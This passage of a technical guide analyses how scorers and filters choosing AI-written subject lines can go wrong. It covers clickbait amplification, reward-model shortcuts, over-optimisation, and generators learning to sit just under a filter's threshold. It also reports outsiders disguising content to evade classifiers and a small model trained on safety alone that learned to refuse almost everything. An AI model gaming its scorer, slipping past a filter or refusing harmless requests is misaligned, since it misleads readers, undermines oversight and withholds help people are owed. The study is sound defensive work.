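| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 47% | 53% |
| 87% | 43% | 57% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% |

A more accurate scorer selects less clickbait if readers mostly dislike it, though even a perfect scorer selects it for 40% of posts. If readers mostly click on it, every improvement in accuracy means more clickbait. Many services probably have some posts where clickbait gains clicks and others where it loses them, since vaguer headlines did both in Upworthy's tests.

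The same calculation applies to false claims. For example, Kuaishou worries that famous names and exact numbers attract clicks whether or not they are in the video.

### How "shocking" took over

Training a language model on click data can make it write clickbait. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) looked for a better way to train a model on the results of Upworthy's headline tests in *Why it Works*. A later version of the study, *From What Works to Why It Works*, uses 23,437 tested headlines. After standard training, the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. Other exaggerated language also became more common, and the vocabulary narrowed. Sudhir (2026) reports a 10- to 25-fold rise in clickbait phrases in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*.

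The standard method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes two headlines for the same article and makes the generator more likely to write the preferred one and less likely to write the other, without a separate reward model. If a word is slightly more common in preferred headlines, many pairs each make the generator a little more likely to use it. These small increases add up, and the generator starts using the word for articles it doesn't suit.

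Selection sometimes favours a text because of luck. Sudhir gives the example of two headlines about the death penalty, one with 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and the other with 26 from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the second headline's 38% higher click-through rate to its wording, but chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time.

To fix this, the team trains the generator on reasons as well as results. A language model reads small batches of headline pairs and suggests why the winners won, for example because they focused on a person or included details that mattered to the audience. The researchers test each suggestion on the rest of the training data and search for the set that works best. They then include these reasons as text in the generator's input while training it on the pairs. This reduced clickbait, exaggeration and the loss of vocabulary, although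 the method doesn't directly target any of them. It helped most when there was little training data.

Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for standard training. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* reports a larger lead for the earlier version. About 150 participants chose the new method's headlines as best 44% of the time, and chose the standard model's headlines and the original human ones about 30% of the time each.

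The two results are compatible if evaluators chose among three headlines both times. The later figures leave 30.5% for a third option, presumably the human headline. In that case, standard training scored about 30% in both versions, and the new method's lead shrank from about 14 points to 6.5. The later figure is safer to quote. Its reported p-value, below 0.001, implies at least about 1,800 separate choices.

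One reason the method found was the "curiosity gap", which is close to Mordecki and colleagues' definition of clickbait. The remedy may therefore replace obvious clickbait with a subtler kind that still leaves out the main fact. A company also can't tell from evaluators' preferences whether a headline is true.

### Why a filter inherits the bias more weakly

The jump to 43.7% came from training. A filter leaves the generator unchanged, and best-of-N can make a text at most N times as likely to be selected as it was to appear in a single draft. If 0.7% of drafts contain "shocking", best-of-5 selects a draft with the word at most 3.5% of the time, even if the scorer always picks it. Reaching 43.7% through selection alone would take at least 63 drafts per article. A real scorer would also miss some chances to pick the word, since the best model that Ye and colleagues trained on Upworthy's tests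 found the winning headline less than half the time.

This limit gives little protection against common faults. If 30% of a generator's drafts exaggerate and the scorer always scores those drafts higher, choosing the top-scoring of five independent drafts selects an exaggerated one 83% of the time.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a reward model that favoured bold text and lists, then measured how selection and training changed chatbot replies. Using the model to choose among 256 replies, rather than generating just one, raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Repeated rounds of training with the same kind of reward model raised another generator's use of bold text from 0.4% to 26.9% and of lists from 27.0% to 55.6%. Selection changed the replies much less than training did, though the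 comparison is rough because the two generators started from different levels.

### Shortcuts that scorers learn

A scorer can favour the wrong text even when its training labels are judgements of quality. If people tend to prefer replies with a certain look, the scorer may learn to reward that look instead of quality, because the look is easier to recognise.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 replies with each of several features and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. An unbiased scorer would prefer the original about half the time. The table shows how often four scorers preferred it, with ties counted as half:

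| Scorer | Bold text | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |

All four scorers preferred bold text and lists, but they disagreed sharply about emoji. Subject lines have no bold text or lists, but they can have emoji and exclamation marks. A company that used GPT-4 Turbo to pick subject lines might have ended up with more spam-like ones. These scorers are a few years old, so the exact figures matter less than the test, which a company can easily repeat by adding an exclamation mark to 200 acceptable subject lines and seeing how the scores change.

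A preference for bold text can reverse a model's judgment about content. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two correct answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 first preferred the more rigorous answer, but switched to the other after the researchers put parts of it in bold. In the test described earlier, Zhou and Li found similar instability when they changed only the wording of the request.

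Very little data can create a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues removed every reply with bold text from a training set of about 72,000 pairs, and the resulting reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the bold version won, the preference rose to 88%. They added this bias on purpose, but a company could introduce one by accident, for instance if one popular sender in its click data always used a certain emoji.

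Reward models can also use length as a shortcut for judging quality. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, had a language model lengthen good replies and then shorten them again without changing the facts. An ordinary reward model preferred the shorter version in only 24.6% of pairs. Given two long replies, one of which strayed slightly from the topic, it did no better than guessing.

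In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add flattery and an authoritative tone to the features that can win approval without improving a reply. For a subject-line filter, a preference for confident wording is probably more dangerous than one for flattery, because it would favour "Papillion allows backyard chickens" over the accurate "Papillion may allow backyard chickens".

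### Why the highest score is misleading

Every score contains some error. Among several drafts, the one with the highest score is more likely than the others to have an error in its favour, so its score tends to exaggerate its quality. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a simple case in which a draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If half the variance in scores comes from error, a draft that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. Expected quality still rises with the score, so choosing from more drafts helps, though quality improves by less than the scores rise. Quality falls only if the scoring has some further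 flaw, such as giving the highest scores to clickbait or false claims.

Over-optimisation is the point at which selecting harder raises the score but lowers true quality. To study it, researchers measure how far selection moves the texts that go out from the texts that the generator would write unaided. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when there is no change. For best-of-N,

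KL ≤ log N − (N − 1) / N

where log is the natural logarithm. The limit comes from ranking all possible drafts by score, from 0 to 1. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of N falls at rank u with density N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 drafts must all rank lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, or log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best draft, log u averages −1/N, which gives the formula.

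The limit is 0.19 for two drafts and 0.81 for five. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be lower when the generator repeats itself. If the generator can write only two different lines, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many drafts it writes.

### The rise and fall of quality

Gao and colleagues had a large reward model play the part of human labellers, which let them measure "true" quality cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and used them to choose among as many as 60,000 drafts. The true score followed this curve:

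gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. At twice that distance, it has disappeared. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve gives:

| Drafts | Divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.16 |

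Choosing from a thousand drafts works no better here than choosing from five, and takes 200 times as much compute to generate the drafts. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models to find out how much training data helps. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If all the comparisons are relevant, going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 12%. Their theory also assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, which clicks often don't.

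Few subject-line filters will ever compare a thousand drafts. But quality can peak much earlier if the worst drafts get the highest scores. Suppose a draft's quality equals its rank from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are clickbait with a quality of 0. Average quality is then N / (N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1), and the chance of sending clickbait is 1 − 0.95^N:

| Drafts | Average quality | Clickbait sent |
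|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.56 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.39 | 56% |
| 32 | 0.18 | 81% |

Quality is highest with four drafts, but the filter then sends almost four times as much clickbait as it would with one. A company that cares more about avoiding clickbait than avoiding dull lines should therefore use fewer than four.

### Finding the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, quality has at most one turning point as N grows. The paper describes a decline as inevitable, but its theorem allows four patterns: quality can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout.

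Their method, HedgeTune, uses this result to find the best number of drafts. The company needs a sample of drafts with both the scorer's score and a trustworthy measure of quality. It converts the scores to ranks and solves

∫ quality(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At the solution, a small increase in N neither helps nor hurts. In the clickbait example, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to four drafts.

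HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-N, which chooses a draft at random but favours high scores. Each draft's probability is proportional to e^(λ × score), so all drafts are equally likely when λ is 0, and the top draft is chosen nearly every time when λ is very large. The three Papillion drafts scored 0.42, 1.30 and 1.90. With λ = 1, the system would send them 13%, 31% and 56% of the time, so "You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep" would still be the most likely choice but would no longer be chosen every time.

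The researchers tested this with a scorer that was correct for 95% of replies but gave higher scores to worse replies among the top 5%. With about 50 or more replies to choose from, a well-chosen λ gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on comparisons with 25% label noise. HedgeTune found settings close to the peak when quality rose and then fell. If a scorer's ratings conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was to ignore them.

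Hedging works less well when there are two goals. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N on robot-control models, choosing among 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding rule violations under every type of scoring error. A filter for subject lines has a similar conflict between attracting clicks and being accurate.

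HedgeTune also depends on the measure of quality. If a company uses clicks as that measure, the method will find the number of drafts that gets the most clicks, and the clickbait will remain. People who have read the source should label the sample instead.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

When a score measures the wrong target, the best remedy is a separate defect scorer that can veto a draft. A penalty subtracted from the engagement score can be too small. For the Papillion drafts, subtracting half the probability of clickbait leaves the clickbait line at 1.43 and the plain petition line at 1.28, so the clickbait still scores higher. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that penalising clickbait directly during training didn't improve results on every measure.

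A veto misses some bad drafts, and a click-based ranking then tends to pick those. In the example where 5% of drafts are clickbait and get the top scores, suppose a veto catches 80% of the clickbait. Then 1% of all drafts are clickbait that passes the veto. If the misses are independent, the filter sends clickbait about 4% of the time with four drafts, compared with 19% without the veto. With 32 drafts, the filter sends clickbait about 28% of the time even with the veto.

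Using fewer drafts limits the damage, because best-of-2 can at most double the share of any fault, but it also reduces the benefit of a good scorer. Nextdoor stayed with two drafts, and five brought no gain in its live test. The wrong-target problem can still occur with only two drafts, as the first table in this section shows.

Using several scorers helps only when their errors differ. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier research found that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. The table of shortcuts suggests why. Averaging the four scorers would cancel out some of their differences on emoji, but all four favoured bold text, so the average would too. Five engagement scorers trained on the same clicks would likewise all give effective clickbait high scores.

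Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates over-optimisation when success means winning pairwise comparisons. This guarantee is useful if the comparisons are about quality, but if they are about clicks, a clickbait line that gets more of them still counts as a success.

Zhang and colleagues deleted every training pair containing bold text or lists, which removed 57% of the data. The reward model's preference for both features almost vanished, but it became less accurate on other tests. They had more success with a model that learns separate scores for quality and formatting, then discards the formatting score. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the researchers had to name the features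 in advance, and a scorer may have learned to prefer others that nobody has thought of. For example, when FsfairX was retrained to remove several known biases, producing OffsetBias, its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

Lu and colleagues reward a reply when another model can work out from it what the user asked, so they don't need to name features. Their reward model chose the shorter version in 48% of pairs, so its preference for length almost disappeared. When it picked the best of eight replies, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%. They warn that the method can reward a reply that is on topic but false. The false reply "Papillion allows backyard chickens" would probably score well because it is on topic.

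A company could add pairs in which an honest subject line beats a clickbait or false one, even when the other line got more clicks. Since 500 biased pairs were enough to create a strong preference for bold text, a few hundred corrected pairs might weaken a preference for clickbait. Nobody has shown that this works for subject lines, and the scorer might learn only to avoid the phrases in those pairs. The corrected pairs should therefore include subtle clickbait, such as "What Papillion neighbors want to keep".

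## How bad text gets past a running filter, and how to notice

A filter that did well in every pre-launch test can still get worse. The generator may learn to produce text that the filter accepts, or the company may switch to a different generator. Topics and tastes change, and outsiders may try to get their own text through. The filter will also miss some faults from the first day, because it never receives the information that would reveal them.

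### A generator that learns to pass

Blocked drafts waste compute and leave readers with a fallback, so a company may train its generator to write fewer of them. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this training often pushes drafts towards the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes.

Suppose a filter blocks subject lines with a clickbait probability above 10%. The company trains its generator to get clicks, and a blocked line earns nothing. For one post, the generator could write any of these lines (the numbers are invented):

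| Clickbait probability | Click-through rate if sent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4 |
| 5% | 5% | 5 |
| 9% | 6% | 6 |
| 12% | 7% | 0 |

The generator learns to write lines like the third. If the probabilities are accurate, 1,000 lines like the first include 20 clickbait lines, and 1,000 like the third include 90. The filter sends all of them, so a fall in the number of blocked drafts can be mistaken for an improvement when more clickbait is getting through.

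Ball and Haupt prove that a draft near the threshold is worth the least. Let t be the scorer's estimate that a draft is bad and τ the threshold. On average, sending the draft is worth U₀(t) and blocking it is worth U₁(t). The theorem assumes that sending never becomes more valuable as t rises, that blocking never becomes less valuable, and that the two are worth the same at the threshold. The filter takes the better option, so the value of the whole system is

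U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}

which is lowest at t = τ. Below the threshold the system gets U₀(t), which is at least U₀(τ). Above it, the system gets U₁(t), which is at least U₁(τ), the same amount.

In the earlier example, a good subject line was worth 1 point, a bad one −9 and the template 0. Sending a draft is worth 1 − 10t points on average, where t is the chance that the draft is bad. A draft with a 1% chance of being bad is worth 0.9 points, and one with a 9% chance is worth only 0.1. Above 10%, readers get the template, so the value stays at 0.

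Ball and Haupt's remedy, Boundary Guidance, uses reinforcement learning to train the generator with the reward

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

Here x is the user's request and y the chatbot's reply. A general reward model supplies u, and a safety classifier with a threshold of 0.5 supplies t. A reply that scores 0.45 on the classifier gets a bonus of 0.05, and one that scores 0.05 gets 0.45. A reply that scores 0.95 also gets 0.45, because the filter can easily catch it. A bonus for high scores makes little sense for subject lines, since a terrible draft and a borderline one both lead to the same template. A company could give the bonus only to scores below the threshold.

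The researchers trained four fairly small models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would have received, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked reply got the lowest rating on both scales. "Full reward" in the table is the formula above, and "safety only" leaves out u:

| Model | Helpfulness before | Full reward | Safety only | Harmfulness before | Full reward | Safety only |
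|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and helpfulness hardly changed for the three larger ones. With the safety score alone, the smallest model lost 34% of its helpfulness because it learned to refuse almost everything. Its rating on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

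These results depend partly on the judge and the classifier. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the safety-only versions, helpfulness fell for the three smaller models and rose only for the largest. When the researchers trained the 7B model with a smaller classifier, ShieldGemma-2B, its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another version of the reward favored more openly harmful replies to dangerous requests, so that the filter could catch them more easily. The filter blocked 305 of the largest model's replies instead of 33, but it missed enough other harmful ones that average harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

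Ball and Haupt compared their models with the untrained originals, not with models trained to avoid blocking, so they didn't measure whether such training makes drafts' scores cluster close to the threshold. Their results therefore support the remedy better than the diagnosis. A company can check for clustering by plotting its drafts' scores before and after each round of training. Ball and Haupt also mention the danger that the generator may write more text that the classifier confidently misjudges, which the plot won't reveal.

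### When the fault isn't in the text

"Papillion allows backyard chickens" shows why a filter needs the source. Without it, a judge has to rely on the wording, which can distort its view of the event itself. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 60 events and asked four language models to rate the event's severity on a five-point scale. Emotional headlines raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with neutral ones, and positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the article reduced the bias by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. The emotional headlines also used rounder numbers, so the tone may not explain the whole effect.

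A model can miss misleading text even when it has the source article. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news previews, each a headline with a picture, that are accurate but mislead by leaving something out (*What's Left Unsaid?*). One preview suggested a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, but the article was largely about public concern that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. Even with the full article, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, caught only 42% of the misleading previews. A version about 30 times as large caught 76%.

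The researchers then trained the small model to write down what a reader would understand from the preview, write down what a reader would understand from the article, and compare the two. This raised the share of misleading previews it caught to 88%, but it also flagged 16% of the acceptable ones, up from 5%. Half the test previews were misleading. If only 50 in 1,000 were, training would raise the number of misleading previews caught from 21 to 44, and the number of acceptable previews blocked from 48 to 152. The real task is probably harder than the test, because the researchers kept only previews on which two labelling models agreed.

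A text's meaning can also depend on earlier messages. *CST* (2026), a paper on moderating web discussions, gives the example of the reply "I agree", which can support removal in one thread and count against it in another. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) gave its classifier the 50 messages before the one it was judging. But *CST* also notes that adding the conversation doesn't consistently improve classifiers, so a company should test whether it helps.

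For notifications, the relevant history is what the reader has already received. One reminder about the chicken petition is useful, but a fifth in the same week is spam, even if each is well written. *Should I send this notification?* explains that a system that considers only the current notification will always send it, because the harm comes later, when people turn notifications off or learn to ignore them. A filter could take the number of recent messages as an input, or the company could limit how many it sends.

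Text that was true when it was generated can also become false later, as "Last day to sign the chicken petition" does once the deadline passes. Nextdoor reused stored subject lines for hundreds of emails. A system like that should also store a date with each line, after which it checks the line again.

The reader's situation is harder to take into account. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the model rated the advice about 5 ("safe"). When told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of debt, illness and isolation, it rated the same advice about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Including up to five facts about the user in the request for advice didn't close the gap.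 The study was exploratory, and the researchers didn't formally check the ratings against human experts.

A company could give its filter data on each reader's debts and illnesses, but collecting that data creates a privacy risk. It seems better to filter more strictly for everyone on topics such as loans and medicine, where a misleading line could seriously harm a vulnerable reader.

### Deliberate evasion

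When outsiders such as advertisers and spammers supply the text, some of them will disguise bad content so that the scoring model gives it the wrong score. Redwood Research's paid contractors showed that a low leak rate on ordinary drafts is a poor guide to how much disguised text will get through.

Better engineering won't produce an efficient filter that works in every case. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also prove that for some kinds of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from safe ones, even if it uses more computing power than the generator. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the filter's running time doesn't grow too fast as the problem gets larger. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography,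 that certain problems take too long to solve.

The result rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a particular filter will fail. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in contrived ways. They also point out that filtering replies is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Anybody who reads the Papillion post can see that the council hasn't voted, so a false subject line is easy to recognise, unlike the cases in the proof.

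### Why Google looks beyond single texts

Generative AI makes it easy to produce thousands of versions of the same spam. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a 2026 Google paper about video platforms by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, argues that judging each item separately fails against this. Every version is different, so comparing it with known spam doesn't work. Spammers also adjust their videos to stay just within the rules. Hundreds of borderline videos from connected accounts are much stronger evidence of spam than a single one.

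Google's system looks for groups of accounts that seem to share an operator, using signals such as uploading faster than a person could. It scores the content across the group, acts automatically when the evidence is strong, and sends doubtful cases to people. For AI-narrated stories, 95% of the automatic "violates" decisions were correct, and those decisions caught 83% of the violations. For sexual content, automatic decisions caught only 68%.

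One published abstract of the paper (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system removed 130,000 channels in six months, and another (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.05%. No version compares the system with a content-only filter on the same channels, so the size of the advantage is unknown. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) also predicts that account activity would improve detection, but doesn't test this.

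A company can look for patterns across drafts even if it writes all its own subject lines and has no hidden spammers to find. A single line that ends "and neighbors are talking" may pass every check, but if the generator used the phrase on 400 posts in a day, the phrase probably raises a line's score.

Honest writers adapt to filters too. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) uses a theoretical model of people who know that a detector screens for AI-written text. Some of them give up AI help that would have improved their arguments, and the result is worse than with no detector. In other cases the detector improves quality or makes no difference. A company that filters other people's text should therefore check whether submissions get better or worse after the filter starts.

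### Drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes a scoring model less accurate without anyone trying to fool it. The easiest kind to anticipate is a change of generator. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers from older, weaker generators to train judges to pick the correct answer. On maths problems, all of these judges did worse on answers from newer, stronger generators.

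Part of the drop may be because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. But outdated training data also contributed, since judges trained on the newer answers scored up to 7.6 percentage points higher on the same test. These judges were still about as good as the old ones at judging older answers, so a company loses little by updating. For two of the three models tested, training the old judge further worked about as well as starting again. The study covers maths and general knowledge, so the numbers may differ for short messages.

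New topics cause similar problems. Most of Singh and colleagues' judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) tested a content score on kinds of spam that its developers hadn't used to calibrate it, and the AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.52, no better than guessing. A subject-line filter trained before an election or an epidemic could do just as badly on posts about it.

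Readers' tastes also change, sometimes because of the messages themselves. Duolingo, the language-learning app, expected new notifications to be especially persuasive until the novelty wore off. An engagement scorer trained in the first weeks of a new style will overrate that style later. The correct label for a text can also change, as it did for headlines about unnamed athletes with coronavirus.

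Another Google paper, *The Synthetic Gap* by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, is named after the time between the appearance of a new kind of AI spam and the countermeasure. They propose using a team of AI agents to investigate suspicious accounts faster, but give no figures for how well the agents work. For most companies, the easiest part of the gap to shorten is the time before anybody notices the new spam.

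### Auditing what was sent and what was blocked

People should regularly check random samples of the texts readers received and the drafts the filter blocked. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) recommends measuring a moderation system by what it finally shows or blocks, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the whole system. For subject lines, the sample of sent texts should therefore include fallbacks, retries and stored lines. Reviewers should see the source but not the scores.

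If a share r of the sent texts is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample of 300, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − r)^300 = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

So if reviewers find nothing bad in 300 texts, the company can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 / n, which means that a limit of 0.1% needs a clean sample of about 3,000. Finding a few bad texts raises the limit:

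| Bad texts found in 300 | Leak rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A clean sample doesn't prove that the filter is perfect, because even with a true leak rate of 0.5%, more than a fifth of 300-text samples would be clean. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they overlook one bad text in five, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit on the leak rate of only about 1.25%.

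To learn what readers receive, the company should draw the 300 texts at random from the emails it sent. If it draws from a list of different subject lines instead, a bad line sent to 50,000 people counts no more than one sent to 50. But a random sample of emails may include the same popular line many times, and the company then learns less than it would from 300 different lines.

The two kinds of mistake need separate figures. Take setting A from the section on thresholds, which sent 86,500 drafts and blocked 13,500. Reviewers check 300 from each group:

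| | Drafts | Bad in sample | Good in sample | Estimated bad | Estimated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 86,500 | 3 | 297 | 865 | 85,635 |
| Blocked | 13,500 | 89 | 211 | 4,005 | 9,495 |

About 70% of the blocked drafts were good, but they made up only 10% of all the good drafts, since 9,495 / (9,495 + 85,635) is 0.10. The second figure is better to track over time. If the generator improved until only 1% of its drafts were bad, and the scorer's error rates stayed the same, 93% of the blocked drafts would be good, but the filter would still be blocking 10% of the good drafts.

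The audit measures false blocks to within about one percentage point, but its estimate of leaks is much less precise. Three bad texts in 300 are consistent with a leak rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the filter could be missing as few as 4% of the bad drafts or as many as 38%. The company can improve this estimate by checking extra sent drafts from just below the threshold and giving each less weight in the total. The company should still check low-scoring drafts too, because a new kind of clickbait may score close to zero.

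### Sending some borderline drafts

Reviewers can label a blocked draft that nobody has received as clickbait or false, but an engagement scorer learns from clicks and complaints, which only sent drafts get. If the scorer always blocks a style that readers would have liked, and the company retrains it only on sent drafts, retraining may never correct the mistake.

The company can avoid this by sending a few borderline drafts to a small, randomly chosen group of readers. Suppose the filter blocks drafts that score above 10%, and 6,000 a day score between 10% and 20%. The company sends a random 2% of these, or 120 a day, and counts each one 50 times in training because it stands for 50 similar drafts. If 15% of them are bad, readers get about 18 more bad drafts a day, compared with the about 1,000 that setting A already lets through.

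The company has to choose the drafts at random. If an editor picks the ones that look harmless, the results will make the filter seem too strict. But the company should first exclude drafts that probably contain falsehoods or that cover sensitive topics, as in the A/B test of strictness. It then won't learn how readers respond to those drafts, so it has to rely on its reviewers to judge them.

### When to retrain

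The company should decide in advance what result will trigger action. Suppose the leak rate is normally 0.5%, so a weekly sample of 300 sent texts contains 1.5 bad ones on average. If five or more bad texts trigger an alarm, chance alone will set it off about once a year. If the leak rate rises to 2%, the alarm will go off in about seven weeks out of ten, but a rise to 1% will set it off in fewer than one week in five. Counting over four weeks instead, with an alarm at 12 or more bad texts, catches that smaller rise about half the time. Each four-week total has about the same risk of a false alarm as each weekly count.

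False blocks need their own trigger, such as a rise in their estimated rate from 10% to 13%. Nextdoor's daily accuracy check combined both kinds of mistake in one number, so a fall in false blocks could have offset an increase in leaks.

Changes such as a new generator, a reworded prompt or a new type of post should trigger a check before any bad text goes out. When the company replaces its generator, it can have the old and new ones write lines for the same posts to see whether a change in scores comes from the generator or from the week's news.

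Some problems that set off an alarm can be fixed without retraining the scorer, so the company should first rescore a fixed set of old drafts. If those scores have changed, somebody has probably altered the software or the judge's prompt. If they haven't, reviewers should look at the new mistakes. If the scorer still ranks good drafts above bad ones but its probabilities are off, a new calibration and threshold may be enough. If it ranks them wrongly, it needs retraining on new examples, mixed with some of the old ones so that it still catches earlier kinds of clickbait. The company should keep part of the audit sample out of the training data to test the new version.

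Retraining the scorer can take days. If the mistakes are all about one topic, such as a local election, the company can immediately fall back to sending the original opening words of posts on that topic until the new scorer is ready.
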